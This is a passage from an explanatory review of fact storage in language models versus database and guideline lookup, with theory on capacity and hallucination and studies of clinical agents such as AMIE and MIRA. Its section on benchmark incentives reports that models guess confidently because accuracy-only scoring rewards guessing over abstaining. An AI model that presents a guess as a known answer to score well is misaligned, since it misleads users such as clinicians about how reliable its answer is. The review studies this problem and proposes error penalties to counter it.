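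*MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) derives the same bound and also approaches it from the other side, with a recipe for building a fact-storing layer whose size grows at the rate the bound predicts. For a simpler kind of layer there is an exact answer. Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, studied a single square matrix of *d* × *d* parameters that has to link *p* inputs to *p* different outputs. Each input must give its own output a higher score than all the others. In the limit of large matrices, this is possible up to the point where

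$$p\ln p=\frac{d^2}{2}$$

For a matrix with a million parameters (*d* = 1,000), the formula gives about 46,500 links. Each link picks one of 46,500 outputs, which takes 15.5 bits, so the matrix stores about 0.72 bits per parameter. This is slightly lower than most of the figures for trained language models.

### Querying instead of storing

Houliston and colleagues then worked out how many parameters a model needs if it can query a database. Their example is the question "Where was Thierry de Sienne born?" The model has to recognise that the question is about a birthplace, write the fixed opening of a birthplace query, and copy the name from the question. The resulting query is `FIND birthplace FOR Thierry de Sienne`. The database returns "Germany", and the model copies that into a sentence.

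None of these steps depends on knowing who Thierry de Sienne is. The team shows how to build a transformer (the standard type of language model) that carries them out with at most eight layers. Its parameter count grows at most with the square of the number of attributes and does not depend on the number of names or possible values. A model built to answer 100 kinds of question would need no more parameters for a billion people than for a thousand. The information still has to be stored somewhere, but 20 billion bits take up 2.5 gigabytes, plus the names, which fits on an ordinary phone.

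The team presented *Tool use is provably more scalable than in-weight memory for Large Language Models* at the ICLR 2026 conference. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them, so the team also ran experiments. They trained tiny models with 2,000 to 600,000 parameters on the birthplaces, birth dates, addresses and occupations of invented people. Some models had to answer from memory, and others could query a database. For each number of facts, the team looked for the smallest model that recalled at least 95% of them.

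For models that answered from memory, that size grew by about 8 parameters per fact. A fact in this dataset carries 7.8 bits on average, so this is roughly 1 bit per parameter. For models with a database, the size also grew at first but levelled off at about 1,000 facts.

Tests on unseen databases suggest why. Models trained on fewer than 1,000 facts did worse on these databases than a model that gives the same answer to every question. They had memorised answers instead of learning to look them up. Models trained on more facts had learned to write queries, which worked on any database. So models with access to a tool learned to use it only when the training data was too varied to memorise easily.

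In a further experiment, Houliston and colleagues took already trained models with 135 million to 8 billion parameters and taught them between 500 and 50,000 new facts. Models that memorised the facts then did worse on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible way to continue a text. The smallest models declined most, and the larger ones also declined once they had learned more than about 10,000 facts. Models that learned to query a database instead did almost as well on the test as before. They learned the query format in fewer than 20 training steps, while memorising took longer the more facts there were. However, the querying models were slower to answer, and their training was sometimes unstable.

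This experiment added facts to a finished model, as a developer would have to do each time a guideline changed. It does not show that facts learned during the original training do the same harm. Lu and colleagues saw a related problem with their company data. When a model memorised two types of facts one after the other, the later ones overwrote many of the earlier ones.

### Memorising sums

*T1* (Kang, Jeong and Cho, 2025) proves a similar result for a small task, checking whether a statement of the form *a* + *b* = *c* is true. If *a* and *b* are whole numbers below *M*, each has *M* possible values and *c* has 2*M* − 1, which gives about 2*M*³ statements, or two billion when *M* is 1,000. According to the theorem, a nearly perfect checker without a tool must store an amount of information about its training examples that grows at least as fast as *M*³. A checker with a tool that checks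 the sum doesn't need to store any of this information.

The zero follows almost directly from the assumption that the tool always returns the right verdict. The *M*³ is more doubtful because it assumes the model memorises each sum separately. A child who has learned to carry digits can check any of the two billion statements without having seen it before, and a model can in principle learn the same rule. The theorem is therefore a better guide to facts that follow no rule. In the team's own test, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters stayed accurate as the number of calculations to check increased. A 1-billion-parameter model became much less accurate, but letting it write and run code made up for most of the loss, so a tool and a larger model were partly interchangeable for this task.

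### Facts that training shows only once

Even a model with unlimited space cannot store a fact that was never in its training data. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, showed that this leads to a predictable rate of hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements presented as fact. Their argument concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from a rule. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives the example that *The Shining* came out in 1977. Sums are different, because a model that has learned the rule can produce them without having seen them.

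The proof uses an estimator that Alan Turing devised and the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 sightings, and 20 of them are of species seen only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. Similarly, the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text indicates how often new text would contain a fact that the training text lacks.

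A model fresh from its main training stage, called a base model, imitates the text it has learned from. It therefore states birthdays for people whose birthdays it has never seen about as often as such birthdays would turn up in new text. It can only guess them, and there are 364 wrong dates for each right one. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". With at least 99% probability,

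$$\text{error rate}\ \ge\ s-\frac{2}{w}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta$$

Here *s* is the number of questions whose answer appears exactly once in training, divided by the number of training examples *N*. The number of possible wrong answers is *w*, and δ measures miscalibration, the gap between the probabilities the model assigns and how often things occur in the training distribution. With a billion training examples about birthdays, *s* = 20% and *w* = 364, the two middle terms are about half a percentage point each, so a well-calibrated base model would be wrong at least 19% of the time. The team also describes a method whose error rate is barely higher than the bound, so the bound is close to the best possible.

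The formula uses the birthdays seen once to estimate how many birthdays are missing. It does not imply that the model gets the once-seen birthdays wrong. But the storage experiments suggest that models also recall facts seen once unreliably, since the models of Lu and colleagues needed dozens of passes to memorise anything accurately.

The formula does not include the number of parameters. More training text may help if it repeats rare facts or supplies missing ones. *Innovation* (2026) points out that, under weaker assumptions about how the facts are distributed, the original bound becomes uninformative when the training text is large enough.

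A finished model can escape the bound by being miscalibrated in a useful way, which in practice means declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues describe a trivial system that never hallucinates because it answers only from a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) reduced false statements in experiments by deliberately miscalibrating the model so that it put more probability on facts it had learned well. Looking facts up is another way to escape the bound. Kalai and Vempala note that a database can help even if it contains only the training text, because a model may lack the space to remember everything it has seen. They also find no clear statistical reason for a model to contradict a document it has been given, since it could check its answer against the text.

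### Why models guess

After the main training stage, developers could teach a model to decline questions it can't answer, but the usual tests give them little reason to. Under plain accuracy scoring, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit.

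Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) show in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that ranking models by accuracy alone can favor a model that makes far more errors. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters of them wrong, while GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

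The team also tried a simple safeguard on four frontier models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice and abstained if its two answers disagreed. This led to fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it.

They propose stating the penalty for errors in the question. If a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, a right one earns 1 and abstaining earns 0, then answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above *t*. With *t* = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. A model that is 80% sure would lose 1 point on average by answering (0.8 − 0.2 × 9), and one that is 95% sure would gain half a point. A hospital could choose a high *t* for drug doses and a low one for suggesting which page of the guideline to read.

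### From the theorems to a real guideline

The theorem of Houliston and colleagues assumes a correct database and questions in a fixed form, where the name in the question matches the name in the database and each question has exactly one answer. The tramadol question did not have this form. A search of real documents can also miss the relevant passage, as sometimes happened in the drug-label tests by Xiong and colleagues. A model with as many parameters as the theorem requires can still fail to find that passage.

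The limit on storage may also matter less for guidelines. The 700 drug labels in the same tests contain about 5.4 million tokens. Even if each token were a random pick from a vocabulary of 100,000, storing them word for word would take about 90 million bits, or 45 million parameters at 2 bits each. A frontier model has room for many times that, so lack of space can hardly explain why GPT-5.2 could not answer most of the single-section questions without the labels. More likely, the details appeared too few times in its training data, among too much other text. For a body of knowledge this small, the better arguments for lookup are that rare facts are hard to learn and that rules change.

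Real facts also have patterns, which reduce the space needed to store them. When Houliston and colleagues made members of a family share a birthplace, address and occupation, models could memorise the data with fewer parameters. Medical rules have some of this structure. A model that has stored which drugs leave the body through the kidneys can infer that their doses should usually be lower when the kidneys work badly, but it cannot infer the hospital's tramadol limit of 200 mg a day.

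However, models don't use every pattern to save space. In the company data, Lu and colleagues found that models saved space when two attributes of the same company were correlated, such as its type and its type code. They found no saving when one fact was the reverse of another, as with "who runs this company?" and "which company does this person run?", or when a fact was the difference between two companies' longitudes and the model had memorised both longitudes. In the last two cases, the model seemed to store the related facts as if they were unrelated.

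### Facts and skills

Supporters of larger models can accept all of this and reply that an agent needs more than facts. It must also reason, calculate and apply rules to new cases. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (Xu, Dai and Zhang, 2026) compares an agent that saves notes about its work to a person with a diary. The diary may be very useful, but the person has to find the right page, and keeping a diary doesn't change what the person can do without it. The paper argues that lasting expertise requires a change in the weights.

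Their main theorem is about combining things an agent already knows. Suppose it has to judge how pairs of drugs interact. With 100 drugs there are 4,950 pairs. The agent can look up pairs that are in its notes, and for the others it has to generalise from the examples it retrieves. If it gets a share *a* of those other pairs right and the target accuracy is *g*, it needs notes on at least

$$\frac{g-a}{1-a}\times\frac{k(k-1)}{2}$$

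pairs, where *k* is the number of drugs. With *a* = 60% and *g* = 90%, that is three quarters of the pairs, or about 3,700. Ten times as many drugs would require about a hundred times as many notes. A model that learns the underlying rule in training may need far fewer examples, because the number depends on how complicated the rule is and not directly on how many pairs there are.

Training loses its advantage if the agent already gets 90% of new pairs right from the retrieved examples, because the formula then gives zero. It also has an advantage only if there is a reasonably simple rule to learn. If each drug interaction is a separate fact, the weights have to store all 4,950 of them as well. Xu and colleagues did not test the theorem on frontier models, and the earlier comparisons they cite favour retrieval for some tasks and training for others.

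They also concede that an agent can look up a skill. The written procedure for creatinine clearance in the previous section, for example, works for patients who appear in no stored case. The model still has to be able to follow the procedure, and that ability comes from training. The three recommend using an external store for information that changes, is sourced or is personal. They would train the weights only on lessons that should last, and check that each update hasn't damaged anything else before adopting it.

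Some evidence suggests that newer models need fewer parameters to reach the same level of skill, but not to store the same number of facts. An earlier study estimated that general capability per parameter doubles about every 3.5 months. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 100 open models with known release dates on obscure facts, such as the founding years of little-known institutions. Newer models did not recall significantly more of these facts than older models of the same size. This would be expected if better training methods can compress a skill but not a list of unrelated dates, and it supports Karpathy's idea of a small model that reasons well and looks up the facts it does not store.

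It is harder to say how small such a model could be, because looking things up also takes knowledge. To turn "her kidneys are bad" into a search for creatinine clearance, a model has to know that the two are related. To reject a passage about extended-release tablets, it has to know that they differ from ordinary ones. The eight-layer model in the proof didn't need such knowledge, because its questions already contained the exact words for the query.

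## What have agents with access to clinical guidelines achieved?

A clinical agent has to look up information about the patient, such as scans, blood tests and earlier treatments, and general medical knowledge, such as what a guideline recommends for a disease. Several studies compared an agent that could look up both with a model that had neither, so it is hard to tell how much the guidelines contributed.

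### A cancer agent and one of its patients

In *Development and validation of an autonomous artificial intelligence agent for clinical decision-making*, Ferber, El Nahhas and colleagues (2025) built an agent around GPT-4 to plan cancer treatment. It could use a version of GPT-4 with vision to describe a CT or MRI image, or the image model MedSAM to outline a tumour and measure its area. Three smaller models analysed microscope slides of the tumour. Two predicted mutations in the genes KRAS and BRAF, and the third predicted microsatellite instability, a sign of faulty DNA repair. All three findings can affect the choice of drug.

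The agent could look up medical knowledge in OncoKB (a database of cancer mutations and the drugs that target them), PubMed (an index of medical papers) and Google. It also had a calculator and a store of about 6,800 documents, including guidelines from American, European and German cancer societies. GPT-4 chose which of the other tools to use and when, but the software always searched the document store afterwards. GPT-4 then wrote an answer with citations.

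The team invented 20 patients, most of them with cancers of the digestive system, and paired them with real images. The record for one of them, patient X, listed a BRAF V600E mutation, a fusion of the genes CD74 and ROS1, and the tumour's position on two scans. GPT-4 found the image files, ordered them by the dates in their names, and sent them to MedSAM with the tumour's position. MedSAM returned the tumour's area on each scan, and GPT-4 used the calculator to find that the area had grown by a factor of 3.89. If the tumour kept its shape, its diameter had roughly doubled, so the cancer was progressing.

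GPT-4 then looked up both genetic changes in OncoKB, searched PubMed and Google for treatments, and ran the slide models, whose results conflicted with the mutations in the record. The agent pointed out the conflict, recommended another genetic test, and set out treatment options that depended on the result. The researchers had to prompt some of the tool use by hand for this patient, so the agent was not fully independent.

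Four clinicians with oncology experience judged the answers by majority vote, and ties went to the less favourable verdict. The agent made 56 of the 64 tool calls that the cases required and addressed 63 of 67 questions and instructions. The clinicians judged 223 of 245 statements correct (91%), 16 wrong but harmless, and six potentially harmful, such as advice to use unsuitable treatments. Six potentially harmful statements among 20 patients is a high rate for a system that recommends cancer drugs.

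The agent's citations were less reliable than its statements. Of 257 citations, 194 (75.5%) supported what the agent had written, 59 were irrelevant and four contradicted it. These errors remained even though the agent had a step for checking its sentences against the sources.

To measure completeness, the clinicians, who had not seen the agent's answers, listed 109 things that a good answer should contain. They made the items specific, for example "FOLFOX and bevacizumab" instead of "chemotherapy". The agent included 95 of them (87.2%). GPT-4 without tools or documents included 33 (30.3%).

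The team ran each case once, so the study did not measure how often the agent would succeed on repeated attempts. When GPT-4 refused to discuss a medical image, they discarded the run and started again. Ahn (2026), in *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?*, concludes that the results support this kind of design in simulated cases but don't establish that it would be useful in clinics.

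### What the gain measures

GPT-4 on its own received the text of each case but no scans or slides, so it could not find out that patient X's tumour had grown. For some patients it replied that it could not solve the case and offered hypothetical answers. For others it wrongly guessed that the cancer had progressed or disappeared. An experienced oncologist with only the same text could not have measured the tumours either.

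The 57-point gain in completeness therefore combines the effects of seeing the patient's data and reading guidelines. To separate them, the team would have needed a third version that had the scan measurements and slide results but no guidelines, database or web search. GPT-4 might have named a suitable drug from memory if told that a tumour had grown almost fourfold and had a BRAF mutation. The hepatitis study by Siepmann and colleagues isolates the effect of a guideline better, because only the attached document differed between its two conditions.

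The quality of the base model also mattered. Ferber and colleagues gave two open models, Meta's Llama-3 70B and Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B, the same tools and cases but a slightly shorter prompt. The table shows the outcomes of the 64 required tool calls as percentages.

| Model | Call succeeded | Call failed | Tool not used |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 87.5 | 0 | 12.5 |
| Llama-3 70B | 39.1 | 42.2 | 18.8 |
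| Mixtral 8x7B | 7.8 | 50.0 | 42.2 |

Most of the failed calls had missing or wrong inputs. Llama also made 62 unnecessary calls that failed, some of them to measure tumours at positions it had invented. In the formula for when lookup is worthwhile, *r* depended heavily on the model here, not just on the search engine, because a malformed call returns nothing. The test does not isolate the effect of parameter count, because the three models also differed in training.

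Ferber and colleagues nevertheless argue against relying on one large general model for medicine. They doubt that it would match specialised models at tasks such as predicting rare mutations or measuring a tumour to the millimetre. No single organisation can collect all the medical data such a model would need, but a hospital with many tumour slides can build a good slide model. Separate tools are also easier to approve, because US and European regulators expect a medical device to have one purpose. Physicians can inspect each tool's output. The team also point out that a general model would need retraining when new guidelines are issued.

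The last argument works only against a general model without search. A future model could read scans itself, without MedSAM, and still look up the current guideline. Better general models could therefore weaken the case for specialised image models without affecting the case for guideline lookup.

The team also expects agents to improve "through further scaling" and names the much larger Llama-3 405B as a promising model for hospitals that want to keep patient data on their own servers. They think a stronger model would operate the tools better.

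### Calculators

Clinical formulas allow a cleaner comparison, because a calculator adds no information about the patient. *Large language model agents can use tools to perform clinical calculations* (2025), by Goodell and colleagues, first tested ChatGPT on 48 calculation tasks and found it wrong in a third of 212 trials. The team then compared three aids over 10,000 trials: retrieving relevant text, letting the model write and run code, and giving it ready-made calculators for particular clinical formulas.

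The ready-made calculators worked best. Ahn reports that they cut the share of wrong answers from 88% to 16% for Llama-based agents and from 64% to 4.8% for GPT-based agents. In *Behind the Paper*, a blog post about the study, the team describe a similar rise in accuracy, from 33% to over 95%, and attribute it to the tools instead of a "smarter" model. The GPT agents' starting error rate was almost twice that of ChatGPT in the first test, so the size of the gain depends on the baseline.

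The advantage of a ready-made calculator is probably that it both contains the formula and does the arithmetic. Even if a retrieved page contains the right formula, the model still has to do the arithmetic, and with a code interpreter it has to recall the formula. A model using a calculator still has to choose the right one and, as in the tramadol example, fill it in correctly.

The results support both sides of the dispute. Llama agents with calculators made far fewer errors than GPT agents without them, so the tool mattered more than the choice of model. But when both had calculators, the GPT agents made less than a third as many errors as the Llama agents, so the choice of model would still make a large difference for a hospital that already has good calculators.

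Writing and checking calculators by hand takes time. *AgentMD* had language models write more than 2,000 of them from PubMed abstracts. Ahn reports that the resulting agent answered 87.7% of a set of medical risk questions correctly, compared with 40.9% for GPT-4. People checked a sample of 100 calculators, which passed 91.6% of their tests. The failures could be serious in use, because a faulty calculator can give the same wrong result for every patient it applies to.

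### AMIE and 21 physicians

Google's Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE) began as a system for diagnosing patients through conversation. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (Liévin, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) extended it to planning treatment over several visits. One agent talks to the patient and another writes the treatment plan, both using Gemini 1.5 Flash.

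The planning agent had 627 guideline documents from NICE and BMJ Best Practice, a British reference work for clinicians. They contained 10.5 million tokens, about five times what Gemini could take in at once. The agent therefore wrote up to five search queries, compared them with the titles and summaries of the documents, and loaded the best matches in full, usually about six guidelines. It drafted four plans and merged them into one, with citations for individual recommendations.

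The researchers tested AMIE against 21 primary care physicians in India and Canada. Trained actors played 100 patients, each with three visits by text chat. Between visits, symptoms changed and test results arrived. Every actor went through the same scenario twice, once with AMIE and once with a physician, without knowing which was which. Three specialists then rated each plan without knowing who had written it. After each conversation, the physicians had unlimited time to consult the same 627 documents.

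The specialists rated AMIE's overall plan appropriate in 95% of first visits, compared with 72% for the physicians. By the third visit, the figures were 98% and 81%. AMIE did not score significantly lower on any of the 15 criteria. Its largest advantage was in describing treatments precisely, for instance by giving the drug, dose and duration instead of just recommending an antibiotic. On the third visit, the specialists found 95% of AMIE's treatment recommendations precise enough, compared with 67% of the physicians'.

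AMIE and the physicians chose suitable guidelines about equally often, between 87% and 94% of the time on every visit. But on the third visit, AMIE's treatments agreed with the guidelines in 97% of cases and the physicians' in 79%. The physicians had usually found a relevant document, so the gap arose because they did not follow it as closely or did not write down as much of what it recommended. Some may have known a dose but left it out, since hospital ordering systems often fill in standard doses and this test had no such system.

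Other features of the test also favoured AMIE. The researchers wrote the scenarios around the British guidelines, but the physicians worked in other countries. Liévin and colleagues note that experienced clinicians depart from guidelines more often than novices do, sometimes because a guideline doesn't fit the patient. Physicians also don't usually see patients by text chat. On the other hand, visits that were supposed to be weeks apart took place only a day or two apart, which probably helped the physicians remember their patients.

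Both sides had the guidelines, so this experiment cannot show how much the guidelines helped. The team's second test can, at least for questions about drugs. It had 600 four-option multiple-choice questions based on official US and British drug information. Physicians and AMIE answered first from memory and then with drug information available. The physicians received the right drug label, while AMIE had to search for it. The table shows the percentage of correct answers by question difficulty, as judged by pharmacists.

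| Questions | Physicians, closed-book | Physicians, open-book | AMIE, closed-book | AMIE, open-book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier (282) | 46.6 | 67.4 | 52.8 | 73.8 |
| Harder (318) | 41.5 | 47.8 | 50.6 | 57.9 |

Drug information raised AMIE's score by 21 points on the easier questions but by only 7 on the harder ones, and the physicians' gains were almost the same. The physicians had the right label in front of them and still got more than half of the harder questions wrong, so missing information can't have been their main problem there. They needed to interpret the label correctly, and AMIE may have had the same difficulty, although failed searches could also have caused some of its errors.

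The test probably overstates the value of lookup because the researchers kept only questions that Gemini needed the drug label to answer correctly. A random sample of drug questions would include many that a model can answer from memory, so the average gain would be smaller.

Gemini 1.5 Flash was an old model by the time the study appeared, and the researchers also tested newer ones. GPT-5, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well as AMIE on the drug questions without its special training, but their task was easier because the researchers gave them the right label. In simulated consultations graded by software, Gemini 2.5 Flash held better conversations than AMIE. Adding AMIE's conversation steps to the newer model brought little or no improvement.

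This is good evidence that a better model can replace the extra training and the fixed steps for planning, drafting and revising each reply. However, in a separate test of the planning agent, retrieving guidelines and reasoning over them did improve the plans.

### MIRA, which follows guidelines from memory

*Nature* published *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026) on 17 June 2026, the same day as the AMIE study. The paper describes MIRA, an agent based on GPT-4o that works inside a copy of a hospital's electronic record system. MIRA interviews a patient, orders and reads tests, makes a diagnosis, prescribes drugs, books operations and arranges admission to hospital. The team tested it on 574 emergency cases from a Boston hospital, covering eight diseases. A second language model played each patient, using the history in the real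 record.

None of MIRA's 11 tools retrieves clinical guidelines. MIRA can search a list of medical procedures, but only to find the right one to order. The researchers used guidelines afterwards to score its prescriptions. The study therefore shows how well a model can follow guidelines from its parametric knowledge when it has good access to patient data.

MIRA correctly diagnosed 87.8% of 311 cases, compared with 78.1% for four board-certified physicians and 71.1% for a group of six that included four doctors still in specialist training. Its prescriptions also followed the guidelines more often than the board-certified group's, by an average of 35 percentage points. In cases of pancreatitis, for instance, MIRA was more likely to order intravenous fluids, as the guideline recommends. The prescription comparison covered only drug treatment, and only patients whom both MIRA and the physicians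 had diagnosed correctly. MIRA's antibiotic prescriptions fully matched the guidelines only for pneumonia.

A smaller experiment shows this stored knowledge more clearly. Physicians often use a score called CURB-65 to decide whether someone with pneumonia needs to stay in hospital, and one called sPESI for a blood clot in the lungs. The researchers gave a modified MIRA 80 cases with the data needed to work out the scores, but did not mention the scores. MIRA still referred to them in some of its explanations. It admitted all 38 patients who needed admission and nine of the 42 who could have gone home.

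Both scores are long established and will have appeared many times in a model's training data. The same is true of most of the guidelines the team used for scoring. Several date from 2019 or 2020, years before GPT-4o came out in 2024. These conditions favour a model without lookup, so the result can't be extended to a recently changed rule, such as the hepatitis threshold, or to one hospital's own policy.

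MIRA sometimes departed from even well-known guidelines. Ferber and colleagues suggest that a lookup tool like AMIE's could close the remaining gaps. They did not test this, although comparing the same agent on the same patients with and without access to guidelines would be simple and informative.

### What the referees changed

The *Peer Review File* for the MIRA paper shows how easily this kind of study can exaggerate an agent's advantage. In the first version, which called the system AIDOC, the agent matched 94.6% of the drugs that patients were already taking, while the physicians matched 5.1%. One referee explained that the gap arose because the researchers had told the agent to list every drug but let physicians write "continue home meds", which the scoring counted as no match. Once the team gave credit for that phrase, a new group of board-certified physicians differed from the hospital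 record in only 11.5% of decisions.

The first version compared the agent only with six doctors of mixed experience, one of whom had just qualified. In response to the referees' criticism, the team added the new group of four board-certified physicians with 7 to 11 years of practice. One referee had asked for specialists in emergency medicine, but Germany, where the study took place, has no separate specialty in that field.

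Another objection was that programs based on GPT-4o had graded an agent based on GPT-4o and might be biased towards its style. A physician who did not know the source of the answers checked a sample of the grades, and agreed with 96.5% of the 200 for diagnosis and 94.5% of the 256 for following guidelines. The physician found no sign that the grading favoured the agent. The researchers ran the 80-case experiment because the referees also pointed out that every patient in the original test had needed admission, so an agent that admitted everybody would have got every admission decision right.

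The simulated patients were a further concern because a language model working from a discharge letter may describe symptoms more clearly than a frightened person in an emergency department would. It might also reveal the diagnosis, which the doctors already knew when they wrote the letter. The team checked 933 conversations and found none in which the patient gave the diagnosis away too early. They could not make the patients as confused or forgetful as real ones, but MIRA and the physicians interviewed the same simulated patients.

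MIRA also ordered more blood tests than the board-certified physicians, requesting 51.1% of those in the original hospital records compared with their 28.3%. One referee argued that an agent that gains accuracy by ordering more tests is "not necessarily intelligent". The team replied that the extra tests were cheap and that MIRA did not order more scans. Still, some of its advantage in diagnosis may have come from having more test results.

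All the cases in the final paper came from one hospital, and the team had left out those without enough information for a diagnosis. The records are available to researchers who register for access, so GPT-4o might have seen some of them in training. At a referee's request, the team added a warning that the results could overstate how well MIRA would do on new cases, but they declined a suggestion to test several thousand more.

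### Open models and when to ask a physician

Hospitals may not want to send patient records to a company's servers. *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making* (Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues, 2026) adapts MIRA's design to open models that a hospital can run on its own computers. As with MIRA, the tools return patient information, not guidelines. On 551 of the MIRA cases, Qwen-3.5, the best of the four open models, diagnosed 90.0% correctly, and the other three scored between 85.3% and 89.7%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, running in the cloud with the same tools, reached 90.7%.

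Open models had improved a great deal since Llama-3 managed 39% of its tool calls in the oncology study, although the tasks were different. Zhang and colleagues still rejected several candidate models, some because they wrote malformed tool calls and others because they could not handle enough text or run on the available software.

The small differences between the remaining models may partly reflect the limits of the test. Physicians reviewed a third of the cases and found that in 4.4% of them the agent's diagnosis was medically valid but differed from the hospital's label, so even a perfect model couldn't score 100%. In one case, the scan showed an inflamed pouch of fat on the bowel, which the agent diagnosed correctly, but the billing system had no code for that condition and the record said diverticulitis. On a harder set of cases from published medical reports, Qwen-3.5 scored 72.2%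 and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS scored 68.0%.

The agents also depended on what the patient told them. In one experiment, the researchers removed the medical history from the simulated patient, which then made up symptoms. The physician agent's accuracy fell from 90.6% to 70.2%, even though it could still get real test results.

The study mainly aimed to find out when such an agent should hand a case to a physician. The team ran each case five times with one of the open models, GLM-4.5-Air. They turned the five diagnoses into vectors and averaged the cosine similarity over all ten pairs to get a score. The score was 1 if all five diagnoses were the same and lower if they differed, for example when the agent diagnosed appendicitis in some runs and diverticulitis in others.

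With a cutoff of 0.90, the agent kept 272 of the 551 cases and was right in 98.9% of them, with three errors. The other 279 went to a physician. The agent had been right about 230 of these and wrong about 49, so the rule caught 49 of its 52 errors, but physicians had to review about half of all cases. The probabilities that the model assigned to its own words were a less reliable sign of whether it was right. When the simulated patient made up symptoms of pneumonia, accuracy fell but those probabilities rose.

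Some wrong diagnoses were consistent too. In one of the published cases, the agent repeatedly diagnosed multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, in a patient with an overactive parathyroid gland. Both conditions raise blood calcium. With a cutoff of 0.85, the agent kept 32% of the cases in this harder set and was wrong in about one in ten of those it kept. The best cutoff varied with the model and its settings, so a hospital would have to find its own.

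Five runs use about five times as much computing as one, and even one run of an agent uses a lot. *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* (2026) found that clinical agents used more than ten times as many tokens as the models they were compared with and took more than twice as long, for "modest performance benefits". Safeguards inside the agents removed 89.9% of hallucinations, but false statements were still common in the answers.

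## What does scale do for reliability on its own?

Clinical agents combine a model with tools, so their results don't show how much the model contributes by itself. Closed-book tests measure the model without tools. The most widely cited ones use short questions with one checkable answer, such as the birth date of a little-known painter.

### Larger models know more

Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) at Google built a test of this kind, *SimpleQA Verified*, from the 4,326 questions in OpenAI's SimpleQA. They cut the set to 1,000 by removing near-duplicates (119 of the originals were about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities), questions whose sources disagreed, and some that were easy for earlier frontier models. The table gives the results, in percent, for three model families without tools, with the smallest model in each family first. The last two columns are calculated from the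 others. "Missed" covers every question the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Wrong among attempted | Wrong among missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | 10.2 | 32.0 | 57.8 | 76 | 36 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 17.3 | 23.1 | 59.6 | 57 | 28 |
| GPT-5 | 50.9 | 43.7 | 5.4 | 46 | 89 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 10.2 | 73.8 | 16.0 | 88 | 82 |
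| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.8 | 69.1 | 3.1 | 71 | 96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3 | 43.6 | 1.1 | 44 | 98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.5 | 21.4 | 66.1 | 63 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2 | 16.3 | 64.5 | 46 | 20 |

The three companies don't publish parameter counts, but they sell the models in each family as smaller and larger versions. In every family the larger version knew more. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered more than five times as many questions correctly as Flash-Lite. The larger versions were also right more often when they did answer, which is what a supporter of scale would hope for. (With search tools, models scored almost perfectly on the same questions.)

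The evidence is more direct for open models, whose sizes are public. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 models on 6,000 questions about business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. The team, from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, had GPT-5 write questions from authoritative sources and kept those that only an expert would be likely to know the answer to. One question was which 2020 Privy Council case dealt with remoteness of damage in contract law. Among the open models, accuracy rose clearly with the number of parameters, as the storage experiments would predict.

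Jackson and colleagues add that stored knowledge also helps agents with search tools, for instance when they have to recognise an acronym before they can write a sensible query.

Accuracy has risen quickly since then. In November 2025 the best models on this test, Grok 4 and GPT-5, answered 39% of the questions correctly. By November 2026 Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 68% on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revised version without the questions that had become too easy. Developers don't seem to have achieved this by training on the published questions, because scores on public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average across 86 models. Getting two thirds of such questions right from a model's weights alone is a good argument for scaling. But it is unclear how much of the gain came from extra parameters, since the developers keep the models' sizes secret.

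In a narrow medical field, size can matter less than training. Cardenal-Antolin, Fellay and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, gave ten models 42 open questions about HIV, from basic facts to long patient cases, as well as versions of the cases with misleading hints. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best and Claude 3.5 Sonnet came second. MedGemma, Google's 27-billion-parameter medical model, came third, ahead of four models with 70 billion or more. Two of those four also had medical training, so such training didn't guarantee a good result. GPT-4o graded the answers, and clinicians checked only nine of them, so small differences in the ranking may not mean much.

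### Knowing an answer and guessing one

The last column of the table shows a less favourable pattern. When GPT-5 Mini did not answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer 28% of the time and otherwise declined. GPT-5 gave a wrong answer 89% of the time. Artificial Analysis calls this share the hallucination rate. If *a* is accuracy and *h* is the hallucination rate, then

$$\text{share of all questions answered wrongly}=h\,(1-a)$$

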